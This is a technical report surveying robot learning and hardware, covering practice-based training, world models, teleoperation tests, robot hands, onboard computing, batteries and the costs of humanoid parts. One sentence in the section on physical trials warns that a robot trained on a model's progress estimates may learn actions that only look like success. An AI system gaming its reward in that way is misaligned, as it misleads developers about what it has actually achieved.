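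Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. For boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

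These gains needed little new data. The robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections, and throughput rose by half. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the recordings total at most 33 hours, compared with tens of thousands of hours for pretraining. But when the team applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same recordings, neither did much better than the controller had before practising. The robot and the data were identical, so the difference came from the software.

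### From one robot to 96

Practice can be quick if it concentrates on the hardest part of a task. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left a large model unchanged and trained a small add-on for the few seconds that decide success, such as pushing a plug into a socket. The large model summarizes the scene in a short list of numbers and proposes a movement, which the add-on adjusts. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data per task, success at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. Half of the robot's Ethernet cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had learned to press the plug against the port and wiggle it, which no demonstrator had done.

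The team gave several rival methods the same amount of practice on the Ethernet task. Two of them, which choose one movement at a time, failed to learn it. At 50 commands a second, an insertion takes hundreds of choices, and the only feedback is whether the insertion worked. The add-on chooses ten movements at once, so it has a tenth as many choices to evaluate.

Other teams let many robots practise together. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 robots shared one controller for eight tasks, including making cocktails and restocking shop shelves. After four hours of practice, which produced about 60 hours of new recordings, the controller scored 0.91 on the four longest tasks, where 1 means completing every step without help. A controller trained only by imitation scored 0.68.

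The largest experiment, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 two-armed robots. The method trains the controller only on successful attempts, but uses failures to decide which parts of those attempts to train on more often. It takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure and searches the successful attempts for moments with similar camera images and joint positions. It then trains the controller more often on what the robots did at those moments. The team tested the trained controller on two robots that had not collected any of the data, with 120 trials per task.

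| Controller | Average success on five tasks |
|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 36% |
| Then trained on human corrections | 81% |
| Then trained on the robots' own practice | 97% |
| People steering the robots | 81% |

In the last row, the same robot bodies did much better under a trained controller than under human operators. An operator can therefore show that a body is good enough for a task by succeeding, but a failure doesn't show that the body is inadequate, even though researchers often treat operators' success rates as the limit of what a robot's body can do.

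One of the five tasks, packing phones into boxes, allows a rough comparison of software and data. The controller succeeded 79.2% of the time before the robots practised and 86.7% after practice with 16 robots. When the team switched off the search for similar moments, practice with 16 robots lowered success to 64.2%. With the full method and 96 robots, success reached 98.3%. Each robot practised for the same time, so the larger fleet supplied about six times as much data. Both the search and the extra data made a large difference, though the 98.3% figure comes from 120 trials with only two failures, and the true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

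Practice beat imitation in every one of these studies, usually with far less data than pretraining requires. That result is more reliable than any ranking of the methods, because each team ran its rivals' methods itself. In the 96-robot study, RECAP got only one round of practice and the *RL Token* method got only one robot.

### Learning from bad recordings

Practice usually produces a specialist that does one task well. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single general model that matched Physical Intelligence's specialists at espresso, boxes and laundry, without further training on any of these tasks. Part of its training data came from the specialists' attempts, so the general model learned their skills.

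Such recordings vary in quality, and a model that imitates all of them learns both good and bad habits. The team therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a high speed.

To test the notes, the team trained eight models to fold laundry. It sorted the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained one model with notes and one without on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of them and on the full set. Adding worse demonstrations kept improving the models with notes but could make the models without notes worse. A researcher who tested only models without notes might have concluded that robots had enough data, when the software couldn't use more.

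Data still mattered with better software. The general model did worse on every task when the team removed the robots' own attempts from its training data. On tasks that weren't in the training data, removing the most varied fifth of the recordings hurt performance much more than removing a random fifth. Software and data each seem to have made the other more valuable here.

The model also transferred some skills to a different robot. It folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all the folding recordings came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as ten expert operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. For new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, success was typically 60 to 80%, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks. The team admits it can't be sure which tasks are really new, since similar movements may appear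 somewhere in such a large dataset.

### Predicting movements or predicting the world

The images and text used to train a vision-language-action model teach it what a cup is but not how a full cup behaves when it tips. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model learns about physics only from robot actions. Controllers built on world models also predict what will happen, so they can learn from every change in a recording as well as from the robot's commands.

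| Type of controller | What it predicts | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | the next movements | repeats a habit from its training data and ignores the instruction |
| World-action model | the next movements and what the cameras will see | loses track of details that change quickly |
| World model with a planner | the result of a proposed movement | chooses a movement because it predicted the result wrongly |

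Zhao and colleagues ran the fairest comparison so far, keeping the data, the network and the training budget fixed. Predicting future images helped under changed conditions and raised success on the standard version of the benchmark from 72% to 96%. Forecasting several future images worked better than filling in hidden parts of a video or matching different crops of the same scene. Learning the consequences of movements therefore seems more useful than learning to see better in general.

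But a model that learns its own description of the world can make the future trivial to predict by describing every scene in the same way. This happened when the team used no safeguard, and success under changed conditions fell to 2%. Success rose to 30% when a slowly updated copy of the network set the prediction targets. Even then, the model tended to keep information about what stays the same in a scene and lose information about what moves, which is a serious weakness in a task like folding clothes. The team had to correct this separately.

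The models in this experiment were small and trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to the best vision-language-action models. The survey also mentions a world-action model that made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as leading vision-language-action models, after training on only about 500 hours of robot data. That comparison is less controlled, because a world-action model usually starts from a video model, which gives it much more knowledge of motion. This difference may not matter to a laboratory short of robot recordings, since video is plentiful.

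A world model with a planner needs only a picture of the desired result, not demonstrations of the task. Zholus and colleagues found that larger models trained on the same recordings were better at grasping, lifting and placing objects with a real arm. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. Using a larger model and more computing power to train it improved the robot's performance without new data, though the team expects further progress to need more recordings.

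The two approaches are also merging. π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, but a separate world model can give it a generated image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues tested the robot on moving food from a microwave to a fridge, when its training data only showed the reverse. Without the images, the model tended to repeat the task from its training data. The world model had learned from internet images what the result should look like, and could generate an image of it for the robot to use.

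### Modular systems and mixtures

In a modular system, one program finds a cup, another plans a path to it and a third closes the gripper. Goldberg's good old-fashioned engineering relies on such modules. An end-to-end controller instead learns the whole process, from camera image to movement. Without modules, according to *ZimaBlue* (2026), demonstrations have to teach the model about space, time and physics. How much data a robot needs therefore depends partly on how much its engineers have built in.

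Modules have trouble when engineers can't foresee the variety of a job. Physical Intelligence quotes a company that packs online orders as saying that conventional automation couldn't handle flexible packaging and constantly changing items. The company values learned controllers because they improve with more data instead of more engineering hours. This testimonial on a supplier's website gives one customer's reasons for switching but doesn't show how much better the robots became.

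Few experiments cleanly compare the two approaches, partly because the leading systems combine them. In π0.7, one model can choose the next step, another draws an image of the goal and a third produces the movements. A conventional feedback rule then drives each joint towards its target. The add-on in *RL Token* is also a module, and during training a person decides when it takes over from the large model.

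*PhysVLA* (2026) measures what engineering adds to four trained controllers in simulation. It leaves the controllers unchanged and adds a layer of rules based on physics and the current phase of the task, so any improvement must come from that layer. But each combination gets only 50 attempts, too few to detect small gains, and one controller was already close to a perfect score.

Anthropic found that language models did better when they supervised a trained controller than when they moved the joints themselves, which also favours a mixture. Engineers will probably keep conventional modules where the physics is well understood and timing is tight, and use learning where variety is the main difficulty.

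### Why simulation works better for walking

Reinforcement learning would be far cheaper in simulation, where a robot can fall a million times without breaking. Simulation works well for walking because engineers know the robot's shape and weight, its feet touch the ground in only a few places, and the ground hardly moves. The robot's own sensors can detect whether it is upright and moving at the right speed. Developers also randomly vary the friction, weights and motor strength during training, so the controller can handle a range of conditions that probably includes the real ones.

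Handling objects tolerates less simulation error than walking does, for example in friction. A foot slips if the sideways force on it exceeds the weight it carries times the coefficient of friction, μ. If a slow step needs a sideways force of only 0.2 times that weight, the robot stays upright whether μ is 0.5, as in the simulator, or 0.3, as on the real floor.

Two fingers pressing on an object of weight W from both sides, each with force F, can hold it up only if 2μF is at least W, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5 in simulation, each finger must press with a force of at least W, and a controller that adds a 25% safety margin presses with 1.25W. If the real μ is 0.3, this grip can support only 0.75W, so the object falls.

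Random variation helps less here. If μ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the force needed varies fourfold, from 2.5W down to about 0.6W. Always using the highest force is fine for a wooden block but may crush a ripe tomato. To grip gently, a robot has to detect when the object slips and tighten its grip, so the simulator must also reproduce the touch sensors. Cloth and cables are harder still, because they can bend in countless ways.

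Better physics programs or some real practice can close the sim-to-real gap. More simulated hours don't, since a controller that trains longer with the wrong friction only gets better at handling the wrong friction. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Physical Intelligence, says the company's researchers regard real experience as essential for reinforcement learning. Simulation is still useful for comparing methods and for tasks in which small errors of force don't matter.

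### General AI models as planners, programmers and researchers

General AI models built mainly for other work can still improve robot software. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), researchers let GPT-6 handle objects by using general-purpose tools, watching the result and trying again, without a separate model trained on robot data. This approach has since become a serious rival to specialized controllers, and XDOF's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how quickly the approach can improve. Progress on computer tasks can therefore carry over to robots, though some of the gain may come from robot data in the models' training.

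A general model can share control of a robot with a world model, as in *World Action Planner* (2026). The general model proposes movements, and the world model predicts their results and searches for better movements before the robot acts. The researchers compare this system with a simpler version in which the robot carries out the proposals directly. They attribute the gains to the world model because the rest of the system is the same.

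General models might also replace some human teachers. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through new tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, by telling it each step aloud. They then trained a planner on these instructions, and the robot did about as well with the planner as it had with the coach. Nobody had to steer the robot to record new movements. An AI system could in principle give such instructions, and *From Digital to Physical* (2026) proposes digital agents as coaches for robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) considers robot systems that improve themselves.

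AI agents could do much of robot-learning research today without using a physical robot. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, designed their controller in simulated experiments, changing one feature at a time and searching for the best settings. An agent can write the training code for such experiments, run them in parallel and analyse the results. The team needed real robots only afterwards, to check the finished design on five tasks.

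### What still needs a physical trial

Doing the computer work faster speeds up only part of a research project. If physical trials take half of the project's time, making everything else ten times faster shortens the project by 45%, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would run only twice as fast.

Physical trials are still needed to measure how real materials behave, to practise where the simulator is wrong, and to test the finished controller. *Physical AI* lists the drawbacks of physical practice, including wear, safety risks and the time it takes to put everything back. In one test by Xu and colleagues, five minutes of useful recordings took about 40 minutes to collect.

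AI can reduce some of this work. A model that interprets images can estimate how far a task has progressed, so a person doesn't have to mark every attempt. But developers have to check its estimates against real outcomes, or the robot may learn to do things that only look like success. Amin and colleagues suggest that robots could also plan how to reset the scene themselves, though people still did this in their experiments.

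Testing is harder to shorten. Showing 99.9% reliability requires 3,000 trials without a failure. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so one robot would need about 125 hours for these trials, not counting resets, while 96 robots would need little more than an hour. Better software therefore makes a large fleet more valuable, and hardware may become the main limit for a laboratory with excellent AI but few robots.

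During the 96-robot run, some part of the system failed every 22 minutes on average, or roughly once per 35 robot-hours. The software restarted failed programs while the other robots kept working, which limited lost time to 1.3%. People still had to repair the hardware and reset the scenes.

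## Tests of what robot bodies can do

Breakdowns and repairs slow a fleet of robots, but a robot's body can also make a task impossible. If a gripper is too weak to open a jar, no controller can open the jar with it. Letting a person steer the robot is a simple way to check whether the body or the controller is at fault.

### The teleoperation test

In the teleoperation test, a person and a controller attempt the same task with the same robot. If only the person succeeds, the body is good enough for the task and the problem is the controller. If both fail, the body may be the problem.

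Most results so far suggest that the controller is the limiting factor. In *RoboDojo*, and with the humanoid in *RoboColosseum*, human operators completed tasks that controllers mostly or always failed on the same robots.

On easy tasks, software can control a robot about as well as a human operator can. *Teleopit* (2026) reports that operators remotely controlling a humanoid got it to pick up a bottle and put it in a box in 96 of 100 attempts. After training on recordings of those 96 successes, a small controller called ACT succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in 19 of 20. Twenty trials are too few to show whether the operators were still better.

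Success rates also don't show differences in speed. Arkhangelskiy (2026) introduced PhAIL, a benchmark in which a research arm moves items from one container to another. It scores controllers by how quickly they succeed, relative to people steering the arm at the same station. PhAIL's *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of results from April, reports that the best of four open models reached 5% of human throughput and needed help from a person about every four minutes. People are much slower when they steer a robot than when they use their bare hands, so how much of such a gap is due to the controller depends on which way the people worked.

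### Why an operator's failure proves little

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) measured how much slower people work through robot arms than by hand. Picking up a pen took 7 seconds by hand and 31 seconds through robot arms, even with the fastest interface in the study. Folding a towel took 234 seconds with virtual-reality controls and 157 seconds with the fastest interface. How long a task takes an operator therefore depends on the controls as well as the robot.

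Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, and they react late. A person takes about a fifth of a second to respond to something they see, and the cameras, network and motors add more delay. If the total delay is 0.3 seconds, a robot hand moving at 5 centimetres a second travels 1.5 centimetres before the operator can stop it. Against a stiff object, even a much smaller error can produce a large force.

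A better interface can reverse the result of the test. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) presents TeleDexter, an interface that lets operators move objects around within a robot hand. According to the paper, operators do this with human-level dexterity and can record tasks that existing teleoperation systems cannot. A researcher with an older interface might have blamed the robot hand for failures caused by the controls.

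A robot's body can do more than even a skilled operator with good controls can make it do. In *SAPS* (2026), 13 people used a real robot with a system that combined their commands with commands from a trained vision-language-action model. The combination succeeded significantly more often than either the people or the model alone, although people intervened for less than half of the time. The robot was the same throughout, so the success rates of the people alone and the model alone both underestimated what its body could do. Trained controllers also beat human operators in the 96-robot study.

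An operator's success is much stronger evidence about what a robot's body can do than a failure is, but one success doesn't show how the hardware will wear. A gripper that inserts a plug today may lose its grip after 50,000 insertions.

Changing a robot's body is a more direct way to find the body's limits. *Pixel* (2026) includes experiments that remove degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, from a mobile robot and measure how much of each task it still completes. With five trials per task and condition, these experiments can detect only large effects, but they test the hardware without relying on an operator's skill.

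### Why hands are hard to build

Newman lists hands first among the technical challenges that robots have to overcome before they can do most physical work. He compares human and robot hands roughly as follows.

| Property | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | about two dozen | up to 27 |
| Touch sensors | about 17,000 | thousands in one fingertip, in some designs |
| Durability | withstands daily use for decades | no dense touch sensor withstands heavy use |

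Some robot hands match the human hand in one property, but none comes close in all properties. The properties conflict, mainly because a finger has little room.

If a robot finger must press with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, eight centimetres from the knuckle, the joint needs a torque of 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 newton-metres. If a motor small enough to fit inside the hand delivers 0.01 newton-metres, it needs a gear ratio of 160 to one. These gears multiply the rotor's inertia by 160², or about 26,000, so the finger yields poorly when it hits something, and friction in the gears makes light contact hard to detect at the motor. The robot maker Agility Robotics describes the problem as building fingers that combine compliance, strength and sensitivity to force.

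Designers can put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as muscles in the human forearm pull on tendons. This makes the fingers slimmer and lighter. But the cables rub, eventually break, and stretch, which the controller has to allow for.

Every additional joint also adds a part that can fail. Suppose each motor, with its gears, fails every 10,000 hours on average. A gripper with one motor fails at that same rate, but a hand with 20 motors fails every 500 hours and a robot with two such hands every 250. For the hand to be as reliable as the gripper, each of its motors and gear sets would have to last 20 times as long.

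Touch sensors are also hard to protect because they must sit where the hand wears out fastest. A cover thin enough for the sensor to detect a slipping glass soon wears through, and a thicker one blurs small forces. A damaged sensor may also keep sending plausible but wrong readings, which can cause worse control errors than having no sensor.

### What touch and better hands add

Touch feedback can help a robot learn even if only the human operator feels it. In *The Missing Touch* (2026), operators used a robot hand to roll a peg, with or without a display that let them feel where the peg pressed. The researchers then post-trained the model π0.5 separately on each set of recordings and tested each version until it had succeeded 12 times. The version trained with touch feedback needed 13 attempts (92% success), and the other needed 19 (63%). If the feedback made no difference, a gap this large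 in its favour would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence on speed is stronger, because the version trained with feedback was significantly faster. Its movements were also closer to those of people using their own hands.

In this experiment, the hardware change helped by improving the data. The operators could record better demonstrations only because they had a better touch display. Researchers who compared only the two sets of recordings might have credited the whole gain to data quality.

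Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, so touch sensing is not always necessary. Cameras can replace it when the contact is visible or when the object's visible movement shows that something is wrong. They are less useful when the robot reaches into a bag or when an object slips by less than a camera can detect.

A test that swaps a simple gripper for a many-fingered hand is harder to interpret than one that adds a sensor. A controller built for a gripper can't drive 20 finger joints, so the new hand needs its own demonstrations, and the result depends on the quality of those demonstrations as well as on the hand. If the hand does worse, the controller may have had too little data to learn to coordinate the joints. In *RoboColosseum*, the π0.5 model failed on the humanoid but did well on a two-armed robot after the same number of demonstrations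 per task. The two robots did different tasks, but a more capable body may well be harder to control.

Robots can already learn some tasks that need several fingers. TeleDexter trained controllers on just 50 demonstrations per task and tested each in 15 trials. One task included driving a nail into foam, and the robot failed only at that stage, where it had to withstand repeated contact forces. Turning a small object in the fingers doesn't test this combination of strength and control.

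### How fast a robot can compute

A robot's computer is part of its body, so it has to be small, stay cool and use little power. In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, an analysis from Stanford and NVIDIA, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the robot models π0, GR00T N1.6 and DreamZero, a large world-action model. They concluded that smooth, responsive dexterity in humanoids requires substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than today's systems provide.

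Other tests of these models show how much the problem depends on the model. The table gives the time each model takes to produce a new set of movements. Jetson Thor is NVIDIA's leading computer for robots, the RTX 4090 is a desktop graphics card, and the other processors are for data centres.

| Model | Parameters | On Jetson Thor | On other processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.7 billion | 53 ms (calculated) | 3 ms on a B100 (calculated) |
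| GR00T N1.6 | 3 billion | 127 ms (measured) | 143 ms on an RTX 4090 (measured) |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | 19.3 seconds (measured) | 6.2 seconds on an A100 (measured), or about 140 ms on two GB200s |

The figures for π0 are the fastest times the hardware allows, as calculated in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026). An optimized program on an RTX 4090 reached 73 to 83% of the calculated speed. The figures for GR00T are averages of the slowest response in each simulated run, so the table can't be used to rank the two small models fairly. But DreamZero is clearly far too slow to control a robot when it runs on a Jetson Thor.

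Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read data from its memory, explains much of the difference between processors. Jiang and colleagues calculate the time for each operation as

T = max(operations / computing speed, bytes / memory bandwidth)

How long a model takes to run depends on whichever is slower, calculating or reading its parameters from memory. The part of π0 that produces movements has about 300 million parameters, which take up 0.6 gigabytes. The model runs this part ten times for each set of movements, so the processor has to read about 6 gigabytes. Jetson Thor reads 270 gigabytes a second, so it needs 22 milliseconds however fast it calculates. A B100 reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes less than a millisecond.

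Larger models take proportionally longer to run. Jiang and colleagues consider producing new movements ten times a second acceptable, but they calculate that on Thor a version of π0 with 9.1 billion parameters would do so only 3.9 times a second, and one with 16.7 billion only 2.1 times. Xiaomi's success rates were still rising at 10.5 billion parameters, so a robot that has to carry its own computer may miss some of the benefit of larger models.

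Software can recover part of the lost speed. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports that storing numbers less precisely and optimizing the program cut GR00T N1.7's response time from 125 to 39.9 milliseconds on the same computer, with no measurable drop in success rate. It seems less certain that robots need much better chips for models of this size than for DreamZero.

### What slow computing does to success

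*Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the computer by keeping the arms, controller and training data the same. The model π0.5 controlled two cheap SO-101 arms, which had to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. With a Jetson Thor computer, the model took 144 milliseconds to respond and the robot succeeded in 80% of 20 trials. With a 32-gigabyte version of Thor's predecessor, Orin, the model took 440 milliseconds and the robot succeeded in 30%. The difference in success rate is too large to attribute to chance.

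The slower computer failed because the robot finished its planned movements before the next ones arrived. The robot kept stopping and restarting, and this jerkiness mattered most when it picked up the tape or handed it over. A faster data-centre processor, which responded in 60 milliseconds, did no better than Thor on this task.

A robot can avoid such pauses by starting the next calculation early, but then it acts on an old view of the scene. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, studied this trade-off in 43,200 simulated attempts. GR00T N1.6 plans 16 movements at a time. If it starts the next calculation with two movements left, each movement must last at least 95 milliseconds for Thor to finish in time. If it starts with eight left, 24 milliseconds are enough, but the robot makes eight movements between recording the scene and using the new plan.

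Starting earlier made every combination of model and computer faster but less successful. With an RTX 4090, success rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and by 31 to 49 for GR00T and Cosmos-Policy. A robot with a slow computer must therefore either work slowly or fail more often, and how much more often depends heavily on the model's design.

A robot's onboard computer can also run out of memory. Pohland and colleagues found that a mobile robot needs about 50 gigabytes to simultaneously hold models for mapping, planning, avoiding obstacles and handling objects. The 32-gigabyte Orin can't hold them all. Thor has 128 gigabytes, but DreamZero alone takes up more than 120.

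### Moving the computer off the robot

A robot can't simply carry a data-centre processor. A single one draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), and it needs liquid cooling. A humanoid normally draws a few hundred watts in total, from a battery that stores about 2 kilowatt-hours. Its onboard computer uses 40 to 130 watts, all of which turns into heat that the robot has to shed.

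The robot can instead send its camera images to a nearby computer. Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 this way, while Figure runs its model on the robot. Jiang and colleagues calculate that even an RTX 4090 over Wi-Fi responds sooner than Thor on board the robot. Chiam and colleagues found that one B300 processor could serve seven robots running DreamZero. Each response took up to about 1.2 seconds but contained 1.6 seconds of movement, so no robot had to stop. They simplified DreamZero's calculations for this test and did not check whether the robots would still do their tasks well.

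A delay of 1.2 seconds might be acceptable for moving boxes but is far too long for catching a slipping glass. A robot that relies on a remote model still needs fast control on board and a safe way to stop if the connection fails. Pohland and colleagues also tested network delays averaging ten milliseconds each way. Success fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of two failures in 20 trials, which could easily be chance.

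### Batteries and weight

The humanoid Figure 02 has a 2.25-kilowatt-hour battery and runs for roughly five hours, according to Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *ROSA*. It therefore uses about 450 watts on average. Its two graphics processors use up to half of this, so moving the computing off the robot could at most double the running time.

Computing takes an even larger share of the power on a small robot. Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, has a 216-watt-hour battery, and its sensors and motors use about 30 watts. With a 6-watt computer that only sends and receives data, it would run for six hours. Pohland and colleagues estimate that a powerful onboard computer can drain the battery up to 160% faster, which would cut the running time to about 2.3 hours.

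A larger battery extends the running time but makes the robot heavier, which Robotics and Automation News' *A look at the key technical hurdles* (2026) describes as a constant trade-off between endurance, payload and total weight. A simple formula shows how the trade-off works:

t = eb / (p + k(m + b))

Here t is the running time, e is the energy stored per kilogram of battery, b is the battery's mass and m is the mass of the rest of the robot. The robot uses a fixed power p for computing and sensors, plus k watts for each kilogram it moves. If m = 60 kilograms, p = 150 watts, k = 5 watts per kilogram and e = 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a 10-kilogram battery lasts 4 hours and a 20-kilogram battery lasts 7.3 hours.

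With these round numbers, the extra weight reduces running time by less than an hour. The lost payload probably matters more, because legs and joints that carry ten more kilograms of battery can carry ten kilograms less of anything else.

Short running times raise the cost of a robot's work more than they limit what it can do. In a factory, a robot can recharge while another takes its place, and Scientific American reports that UBTECH's humanoid Walker S2 can replace its own battery. A robot on a building site or in a disaster area may not be able to do either.

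### Falls and breakdowns

Falls are a special problem for legged robots. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five metres, which can break a hand or injure a person. A robot of the same shape but half the height has an eighth of the mass and falls half as far, so it releases a sixteenth of the energy. Videos of small humanoids tumbling and getting up again are therefore poor evidence of how well a full-sized one would withstand a fall.

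Legs also make a robot harder to stop safely. A fixed arm can brake its joints and stay where it is, but a humanoid that loses power usually falls over.

In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Gordon (2025) reports that robots that can run and do backflips still struggle with simple human movements. A backflip takes more power than climbing a stair, so a robot that can do a backflip has strong enough legs for stairs, and lack of strength is not the main reason humanoids fall. On stairs, a robot also has to see where each step is and adjust when its foot lands in the wrong place, which is mostly a matter of control.

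There is less evidence on breakdowns. Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* describes a run in which three Figure 03 humanoids sorted nearly 250,000 packages without a hardware failure. In a separate ten-hour race, a robot took 2.83 seconds per package and a person took 2.79, so the robot's body was fast enough for this job, at least compared with one person.

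Moving 250,000 packages at 2.83 seconds each takes about 197 hours, which suggests that only one robot worked at a time and the run amounts to about 200 robot-hours rather than 600. By the 3/T rule, a robot with no failures in 200 hours could still break down every 67 hours on average. Showing that it averages 2,000 hours between failures, about a year of single shifts, would take 6,000 robot-hours without a failure. Even that would mostly test wear from moving packages, which strains fingers less than using tools does.

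### Which tasks the body limits

Many of these limits apply only to certain kinds of robot.

| Limit | Fixed arm on mains power | Wheeled robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | none | battery, but weight matters less | battery |
| Computing | can use a large computer by cable | needs a good wireless link for large models | needs a good wireless link for large models |
| Falls | none | unlikely | serious |
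| Where it can work | one station | level floors without clutter | almost anywhere a person can, in principle |
| Hands and touch | same problem | same problem | same problem |

A wheeled robot can carry batteries and computers more easily, but Newman points out that it can't climb stairs, step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard. Anyone who needs those abilities has to accept the limits in the last column.

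The robot's body is usually good enough for picking, packing, sorting and folding at a fixed station. Operators can do these tasks with existing arms, and trained controllers have exceeded 90% success on several of them. Epoch AI finds that robots already pick thousands of types of object reliably in warehouses, where the surroundings are stable and the task is simple, but that most handling outside such places remains in the laboratory. The same arm can work in a warehouse or a kitchen, so the difference comes largely from how much the controller has to handle. The challenges that come after hands in Newman's list are also mostly matters of software and data, including making sense of cluttered scenes, planning and reacting to surprises, and knowing what the user wants.

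The body is more likely to be the limit when a robot has to feel something it can't see, such as a screw behind a panel, or grip tools hard with several fingers. It also limits robots that have to carry heavy loads on stairs, work full shifts far from a charger, or use a large model where there is no network. Durability may become the main limit for jobs that robots can already do, because a hand that needs repair every few hundred hours can be good enough for a laboratory but too expensive for a factory.

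## Parts, prices and supply chains

Whether a robot hand is too expensive for a factory depends on its price and how long it lasts. Prices, delivery times and output figures show whether companies can build robots in large numbers and at what cost, but they are weak evidence that the robots are useful.

### What is in a humanoid

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for a typical humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000. The table applies McKinsey's percentages to a robot with $50,000 of parts.

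| Part | What it does | Share of parts cost | Cost | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | move the joints | 40–60% | $20,000–30,000 | plenty of motors, few makers of precision gears and roller screws |
| Sensors | detect surroundings, position and force | 10–20% | $5,000–10,000 | plenty of cameras, few force and touch sensors |
| Computer and control | run the controller and drive the motors | 10–15% | $5,000–7,500 | plenty of chips, but no standard safety-certified system |
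| Structure | holds everything together | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 | few obstacles |
| Battery | supplies power | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 | plentiful, thanks to electric cars |

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. McKinsey usually counts hand parts as actuators and sensors. It doesn't price gears, screws and magnets separately from the actuators that contain them.

Actuators make up more than 30% of parts cost in high-end humanoids and can exceed 50% in basic ones, according to figures from the research firm Interact Analysis in RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025). High-end robots also have expensive hands, chips and sensors, so the body's joints account for less of the total.

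Hands are especially expensive. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, according to McKinsey. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to leverage EV experience and Chinese partners to ace humanoids market* estimates that the current version costs more than $60,000 to make and that its hands account for nearly 20% of the parts cost. If parts make up most of the $60,000, a pair of hands costs roughly $10,000. Some of the motors have to be only 6 to 8 millimetres across. One supplier quoted by 张 (2026), in *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*, said this requires better magnetic materials as well as better manufacturing. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA priced humanoid parts for cheap, mid-range and high-end robots, and its *Renaissance of hardware* identifies flexible hands as the biggest bottleneck.

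Six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in all three directions, are expensive because the maker has to calibrate each one by applying known forces. McKinsey notes that few companies have the equipment for this and that little of the work is automated. Cars don't need such sensors, so robot makers can't benefit from the car industry's large factories as they do with motors and batteries.

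All these figures are analysts' estimates, and forecasts are even less certain. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by another consultancy, Roland Berger, uses interviews and a market model to project that the parts of a full-sized humanoid will cost about $11,000 in 2035, including $4,000 for the body's actuators and $1,400 for the hands. The combined cost of actuators and hands would have to fall by 73 to 82% from the $20,000 to $30,000 in the table.

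### Why precision gears and screws are slow to make

Many robot joints contain a harmonic drive, a compact gear with almost no play. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup that has teeth on the outside. The plug presses these teeth into a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, so the cup turns at one hundredth of the motor's speed.

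The steel cup in a strain wave gear bends twice with every turn of the motor. At 3,000 turns a minute it bends 360,000 times an hour, so a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. According to McKinsey, new production lines need special tools and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve the gears. Robot makers can instead use planetary or cycloidal gears, which are easier to produce in large numbers.

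Optimus also has linear actuators, which push and pull. In these, a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push with a force of

F = 2πηT / l

where T is the motor's torque, l is the distance the screw advances per turn and η is its efficiency. With a torque of 1 newton-metre, an advance of 5 millimetres and an efficiency of 80%, the screw pushes with about 1,000 newtons, enough to hold up 100 kilograms.

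In a ball screw, balls roll between a threaded shaft and a nut. A planetary roller screw has threaded rollers instead of balls. The rollers touch the threads at many more points, so the screw can carry heavier loads in the same space, but only if the threads match very precisely. Makers harden the steel to resist wear, but hardening slightly distorts it, so they grind the threads to their final shape afterward.

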